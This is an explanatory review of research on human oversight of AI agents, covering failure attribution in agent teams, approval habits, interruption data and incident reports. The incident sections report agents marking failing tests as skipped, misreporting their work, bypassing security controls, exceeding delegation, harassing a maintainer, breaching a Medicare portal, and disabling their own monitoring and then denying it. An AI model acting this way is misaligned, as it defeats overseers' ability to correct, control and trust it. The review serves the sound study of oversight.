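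Three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging agent teams labelled the traces. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement before discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, so experienced developers sometimes disagreed even with complete traces. The paper describes the annotators as dividing the traces evenly among themselves and does not report how many traces more than one person labelled, so it is unclear how many cases these figures are based on.

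In Chen and colleagues' tests, an AI agent that could search the complete traces named the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent, compared with 54 and 17 per cent when it had only the outputs. The researchers did not test whether people agree more when they have complete traces.

Complete traces can show what each agent knew, but not how to assign responsibility. Chen and colleagues assign it to the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and they treat a mistake as recoverable if a later agent has the job of catching it. If the writer in the ferry team had instructions to check every price against the question, the writer would be responsible under this rule, because the team could still have recovered until the writer missed the error. The planner or the searcher would still be responsible under Zhang and colleagues' rule.

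With complete traces and a fixed rule, most failures may well have a single right answer. But the choice of rule depends on how the answer will be used. A developer trying to improve the team's searches needs to know about the searcher's mistake, while one deciding whether the team's checks work needs to know about the writer's.

### Several valid answers

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that for many failures there is no single right answer about which step was the mistake. In one of its examples, a team starts by writing code. One analyst thinks this was a mistake because the team should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was acceptable.

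The MP-Bench dataset contains 289 logs. Three experts were recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, after interviews and tests on sample logs. They independently judged every step of every log and did not have to reach a consensus. For each step that they thought had contributed to the failure, they explained why and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

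| Experts who flagged the step | Share of all flagged steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

These shares imply that when one expert flagged a step, another expert chosen at random had also flagged it only about 48 per cent of the time. In and colleagues leave the disagreements unresolved and rank the steps by how many experts flagged them, so developers can start with the problems everyone recognised.

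Agreement was low partly because the experts could flag as many steps as they liked. An expert who flagged steps readily would often disagree with one who flagged few, even if both would have chosen the same step as the worst. An expert who flagged a step that nobody else did may have had a different but reasonable view of how to do the task, or may have misread the log. The percentages don't distinguish these cases, but readers can check the written explanations.

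Experts agreed much more often in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Three annotators independently examined 536 failures by agent teams on web tasks, and a fourth made the final decision. All three chose the same step in 74 per cent of cases, and at least two did in 96 per cent. Unlike In and colleagues' experts, they had to choose one step, the earliest at which an intervention would be useful. They had also practised on shared examples and followed common guidance. The tasks and teams differed too, but clear instructions probably account for part of the higher agreement. Other steps may therefore be reasonable answers even where the experts agreed.

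### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

Analysts can sometimes test a proposed correction by rerunning the team with it. Luan and colleagues wrote software that records every response from the language models and tools during a run. It can then restart the team and supply the recorded responses up to the step to be corrected. The software applies the correction at that step and lets the rest of the run proceed normally.

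Intervening once at a suspicious step rescued 20 per cent of the failed runs. Luan and colleagues also tried three ways of restarting the whole task, including one in which a critic agent gave advice based on the failed answer. None rescued more than 7 per cent, even with up to three attempts.

Some of the other 80 per cent of interventions may have been at the right step. The software prompted the agent to act differently, for example by choosing an action that would make progress, but did not supply the correct action. The agent might then have made a new mistake, or another agent might have made an unrelated one later.

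A successful rescue is not conclusive either, because the same team can behave differently each time it runs. When Luan and colleagues reran the failed tasks without any correction, the same failure recurred only 68 per cent of the time. An analyst can therefore speak only of the probability that a correction would have led to success. Suppose correcting the planner would raise the ferry team's chance of success from 10 to 60 per cent, and correcting the searcher would raise it to 90 per cent. The planner made the decisive error if a correction only has to make success more likely than not, but the searcher did if success has to be nearly certain. An analyst would have to replay each correction many times to estimate these probabilities.

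### Types of failure

Experts can also classify failures by type. The best-known scheme is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which appeared in 2025. Its developers had six experts analyse seven agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and identified 14 types of failure in three groups:

- Specification issues include ignoring a requirement of the task and repeating steps that are already finished.
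- Inter-agent misalignment includes withholding information that another agent needs and ignoring what another agent has said.
- Task verification problems include stopping too early and failing to check the result properly.

The developers reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which indicates very high agreement. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

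For example, if two experts choose the same type 90 per cent of the time and would do so 20 per cent of the time by chance, kappa is 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.88.

However, the developers refined the taxonomy through repeated studies of how well their annotators agreed. The figure is therefore evidence that people can apply the definitions consistently after working on them together, but newcomers to the taxonomy might agree less. Luan and colleagues condensed the most common MAST types into four, such as breaking a constraint or repeating actions without making progress. Their three annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 for the main type, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

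Agreement can be much lower when the category is hard to define. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a kappa of only 0.40 when judging whether agents had properly grounded their discussions, for instance by confirming facts before relying on them. Finer distinctions also reduce agreement. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators who could see the list of categories had an overlap of 0.82 for broad types and 0.73 for detailed ones. Overlap is the number of labels the annotators shared divided by the number that either used. Unlike kappa, it does not correct for chance, so the two measures are not comparable.

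How an analyst classifies a failure can depend on which agent the analyst blames. The two analysts of the ferry team's failure would choose types from different groups. The one who attributes the decisive error to the planner would classify the failure as withholding information from another agent, while the one who attributes it to the searcher would classify it as ignoring a requirement of the task.

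### Knowing that the team had failed

The experts who labelled decisive errors in these logs knew that every team had failed. They never had to decide whether anything was wrong, so the studies don't measure a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for detecting failure. Chen and colleagues' collection would be a good starting point for measuring both, because it also includes 160 successful runs. Experts could read a mixture of successful and failed logs without knowing which were which, and stop partway through each to say whether the team was in trouble.

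The experts also knew what happened after each step. Once an analyst knows that the ferry team answered £40, the instruction to "find the adult fare" looks like an obvious mistake, but a supervisor who saw it during the run would have had little reason to object. If the searcher had reported both fares, the instruction would have done no harm. Whether an action is decisive can depend on what other agents do later, so even a perfectly attentive supervisor could not always identify a decisive error when it happened.

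Early errors are sometimes hard to locate even with the complete log. In the Magentic-One traces that Chen and colleagues tested, software found the step with the decisive error in 8 per cent of cases when it was in the first third of the run and 52 per cent when it was in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake may have no visible effect until a later step fails.

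Finally, the experts could take as long as they needed. Those in the study by In and colleagues spent an average of 31 minutes on each Magentic-One log, or nearly a minute on each of its roughly 33 steps. Someone auditing a failure afterwards might have that much time, but a person checking several agents while they work usually would not.

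## Field studies, surveys and incidents from deployed systems

Researchers have visited workplaces, surveyed users and analysed usage records to study how people supervise agents in their ordinary work. Companies and journalists have also published accounts of individual failures. These sources can show what supervisors do and some of what they catch, but not their hit rate.

### Checking agents in a laboratory

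In a study for the research institute Data & Society, published in July 2026, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can carry out its routine analyses. The study covers three ways of overseeing an agent. Supervisors can audit a run after it finishes, monitor it while it happens, or steer it by setting the task, permissions and limits beforehand.

An audit revealed the agent's shortcut in the fruit fly task, but only after the run was over. Audits also take a lot of work because the relevant records are scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory. Even with all of these records, users often cannot work out why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint. The agent's own explanation may also be incomplete or wrong.

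In the monitoring example, the agent labels each frame of a video by whether a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plots the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If both rise together, something has gone wrong with the data, and Ryo can see this in seconds without reading any code. A second plot shows a leg's speed, with a dotted line marking the threshold above which the leg counts as swinging.

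These plots would not reveal the indexing error that worries the laboratory, which shifts every label by one frame. At 100 frames a second, one frame is half a per cent of the width of a two-second plot, so the legs would still alternate and the labels would look about right. The example also hardly counts as live monitoring, because the team ran agents on prepared tasks and examined the results afterwards. It shows what a useful cue looks like, but not whether a supervisor could act on one in time to stop a run.

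One question in steering the agent was how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution", in which case a good result would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. In one small comparison, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run.

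Steering can prevent only failures that someone has anticipated. An instruction to average each fly's speed separately would probably have prevented the one-fly shortcut, but biologists might not think to write something so obvious until an agent had got it wrong.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the agent can do and how it fails, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and timely intervention. They argue that intervention depends on the other three. For example, a supervisor with a pause button who does not know about the indexing problem has no reason to press it. In their view, companies mostly supply buttons and confirmation prompts because these are easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. The argument is plausible, but the cases come from one laboratory where people's job was to evaluate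 agents, and the study did not test whether adding a missing component helps people catch more failures.

### What developers approve

Confirmation prompts work only if people read them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they check the code agents write and the actions agents ask to take. The two need separate checks because a harmful command may leave no trace in the finished code.

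About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. Among the other developers, the figure was 67 per cent, which is not significantly different. Careful code review was therefore a poor predictor of care with commands. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an agent has changed, approved four of the seven types of action without close review less often than others did.

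Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents seemed less careful. Seventy per cent of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Careless approval may lead to incidents that people then know about, and those who understand the risks may be stricter about what they call a close review, so the gap does not mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

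Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its requests to take an action but reject 39 per cent of its plans. The high approval rate for actions does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97 per cent of requests if that share were harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so human approval would have added very little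 as a second check.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But the drop from 17 to 5 per cent is large, and the decline within sessions fits the laboratory research on complacency.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they did so 3 per cent of the time, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests of all kinds, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. On this rough estimate, they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and very reluctant to reject either. With the same sensitivity but no bias towards approving or rejecting, they would have caught about 65 per cent of the dangerous commands and rejected about 35 per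 cent of the harmless ones.

### Better judgement or a different habit

People give an agent more freedom as they gain experience with it, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

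Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. It also suggests that experienced users may have better instincts about when to step in. The first claim is well supported, but the second does not follow from the figures.

Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, but someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it. Suppose that people at every level of experience interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when they do not. If 20 per cent of turns run without approvals, the overall interruption rate is 5 per cent. If 40 per cent do, it is 9 per cent. The entire increase would then come from more turns running without approvals, with no improvement in anyone's judgement.

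A gap as wide as 1 to 21 per cent is probably unrealistic. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns across several styles of working, including one in which the agent wrote all the code. Turning off approvals may therefore explain only part of the increase. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and they may have been unusual from the start. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

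Many interruptions have little to do with aberrant behaviour. In 32 per cent of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Users make most of their corrections after the agent has stopped. In *SWE-chat*, they pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts.

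Frequent interruption is not a consistent sign of good supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent also improved over that period, so it may have needed less correction.

The usage data show that people's habits change with experience, but not whether their judgement improves. To find that out, researchers would have to sample turns at random, establish which ones were going wrong, and compare how often new and experienced users interrupted each kind.

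### The failures that users report

Users' accounts give some idea of what they notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. They found 4,367 posts about agents that had handled a task in a way the user did not expect, and divided the failures into 23 types. In one case, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later found it had missed one. In another, a user asked an agent to make some failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped instead.

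The researchers then recruited 73 people who often delegated work to agents. Each read short scenarios about five of the failure types and said whether they had experienced anything similar. The results varied widely.

| Type of failure | People who had experienced it |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user despite evidence to the contrary | 15 of 17 |
| Too much flattery or apology | 13 of 16 |
| Sounding more certain than the evidence allows | 13 of 17 |
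| Running on without making progress | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check while missing its purpose | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 1 of 14 |

The first three are visible in what an agent writes to the user, while the last three can easily happen without the user seeing them. Someone whose agent had bypassed a security control without their knowledge would have answered "no". Across all 23 types, people were more likely to report experiencing the failures that participants considered easy to notice (rank correlation 0.46). The table may therefore reflect how visible the failures are as much as how common they are.

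Memory also limits what people report. Before participants saw any scenarios, they had to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant, and between them they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 81 per cent of those who later read about it said they had experienced it. Neither how often participants recalled a type of failure nor how often it appeared on Reddit was related to how many participants had experienced it. An interviewer who simply asks people what has gone wrong will probably miss many failures.

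Participants also rated how likely they would be to keep delegating after each failure. Those who had experienced a failure gave ratings 0.87 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They also rated the failure 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice.

Experience may have taught them how to cope. One participant, whose agent had made changes beyond the task, now reads the full list of changes before accepting them instead of relying on the agent's summary. But Mittal and colleagues did not measure the same people's willingness before and after a failure. They also recruited only frequent users, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up on agents after a disaster. A simple explanation for the difference in noticeability is that people can report a failure only if they noticed it.

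Participants generally expected the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice. Bypassing a security control discouraged participants from delegating more than other failures did, with an average willingness of 2.14 out of 5.

### Who noticed, and how late

Published incidents sometimes show who discovered a failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error until it had affected later steps or other people. In one case, Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department. It contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. In another case, the coding agent of the company Lovable wrote a login check backwards, so that it admitted the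 people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users. The faulty work looked normal, as did the silent defects that programmers missed in experiments.

In 261 incidents, some of which also involved an unnoticed error, an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. These failures can be easier to notice. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31, resulting in an unexpected charge and a delivery that were hard to overlook. In other cases, someone other than the supervisor was best placed to notice. When a volunteer software maintainer rejected an agent's code, the agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

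OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

The delay before the public learns of an incident can include both the time before anyone notices it and the time before they tell anyone else. Starting in mid-May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that outside researchers documented the edits and that Reuters then reported OpenAI had known about them for weeks. OpenAI replied that it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The public learned about the edits nearly four months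 after they began, but only the last few weeks of that delay were clearly due to OpenAI's silence.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or to report it, the government could do nothing about it for three months.

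Fortune (2026) reported that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they wrote their queries about FBI crime data, along with one user's access key, into a log that anyone could read. Each request might have looked like ordinary web traffic, but the total was plainly abnormal to anyone who checked the page.

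By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*. The warnings suggest that many of these organisations had not spotted the agents themselves, though some may have. The agents' own reports cannot replace outside evidence. In one case, an agent weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

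### A fleet of cars in a power cut

Robots can cause trouble for their supervisors even when the supervisors miss nothing. In December 2025, a power cut left traffic lights dark across much of San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. According to Waymo's account of the event, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is right. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

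Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise usually assume that the robots need help at different times. Suppose ten people answer requests from autonomous cars, and each request takes 30 seconds. They can handle 20 requests a minute, which is more than enough if five arrive each minute. If a power cut raises that to 40 a minute, 200 requests will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car will wait ten minutes for an answer, even to an easy question. Adding cars and staff in proportion would not shorten the wait, because the same event affects all the cars.

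A taxi standing at a junction was following its instructions, but a driver stuck behind it would have seen no reason for the stop and could reasonably have thought the car had broken down. It is harder to say whether the fleet was behaving correctly, because each car did what its designers intended, but together they blocked streets, which was not part of the task.

If the cars had mostly chosen the right action before they asked, most of the confirmation requests were in effect false alarms. They cause little delay on an ordinary day, when someone answers within seconds. Waymo said it had introduced the requests as a precaution when its service was new, and was revising them to suit a larger fleet.

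### Missing failures and missing false alarms

The public learned about Waymo's backlog because the cars were standing in the street. Most records of failure similarly depend on the failure being visible. Wang and colleagues point out that public databases rarely include failures that nobody noticed or that an organisation caught internally. Somebody eventually detected even the 152 failures in their study labelled "undetected".

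Incident reports can badly distort comparisons between types of error, because people notice some types more often than others. Suppose that agents delete the wrong file 1,000 times and use the wrong figure in a calculation 1,000 times. If people notice 90 per cent of the deletions but only 5 per cent of the wrong figures, and report every error they notice, the reports will contain 900 deletions and 50 wrong figures. A reader would think that deletions were 18 times as common.

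The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. Undetected errors appear in 25 per cent of Wang and colleagues' incidents in which the user took part at every step, but in 16 per cent of those in which the agent worked more independently. Independent agents might make fewer such errors, or their errors might be harder to discover. Wang and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about how common each kind of failure is.

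The overlap between the two databases gives a rough idea of how many incidents are missing. One had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, with six incidents in both, so together they covered 30 different incidents. If each database had collected its incidents independently, this overlap would imply a total of about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6). The true number is probably higher, because both databases rely on news reports and so tend to pick up the same stories. The calculation also cannot account for incidents that no journalist could have heard about.

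Companies decide much of what journalists hear about incidents. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like OpenAI's. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company has a new process for reporting safety issues internally. If the process works, OpenAI may publish more cases without its agents behaving any worse. A company that looks for problems less carefully, or publishes fewer of them, will seem to have better-behaved agents.

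False alarms are reported even less often. A developer who wrongly stops an agent may never find out, and has little reason to post about it if they do. Companies can also count false alarms as successes. Anthropic says that its automated check blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". A check that blocked harmless commands could produce the same figure, so Gusto would need to know how many of the blocked commands were dangerous to judge how useful the check was.

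An organisation could fill some of these gaps by auditing random samples of its agents' runs, both those that supervisors flagged and those they didn't. Suppose supervisors flag 500 of 10,000 runs in a month. If auditors find a serious error in 4 of 200 unflagged runs, supervisors probably missed about 190 such runs that month. If auditors find nothing wrong in 60 of 100 flagged runs, about 300 of the 500 flags were false alarms. These estimates would leave out errors that the auditors also missed, so the auditors would need time to check the work itself and not just the agent's account of it.
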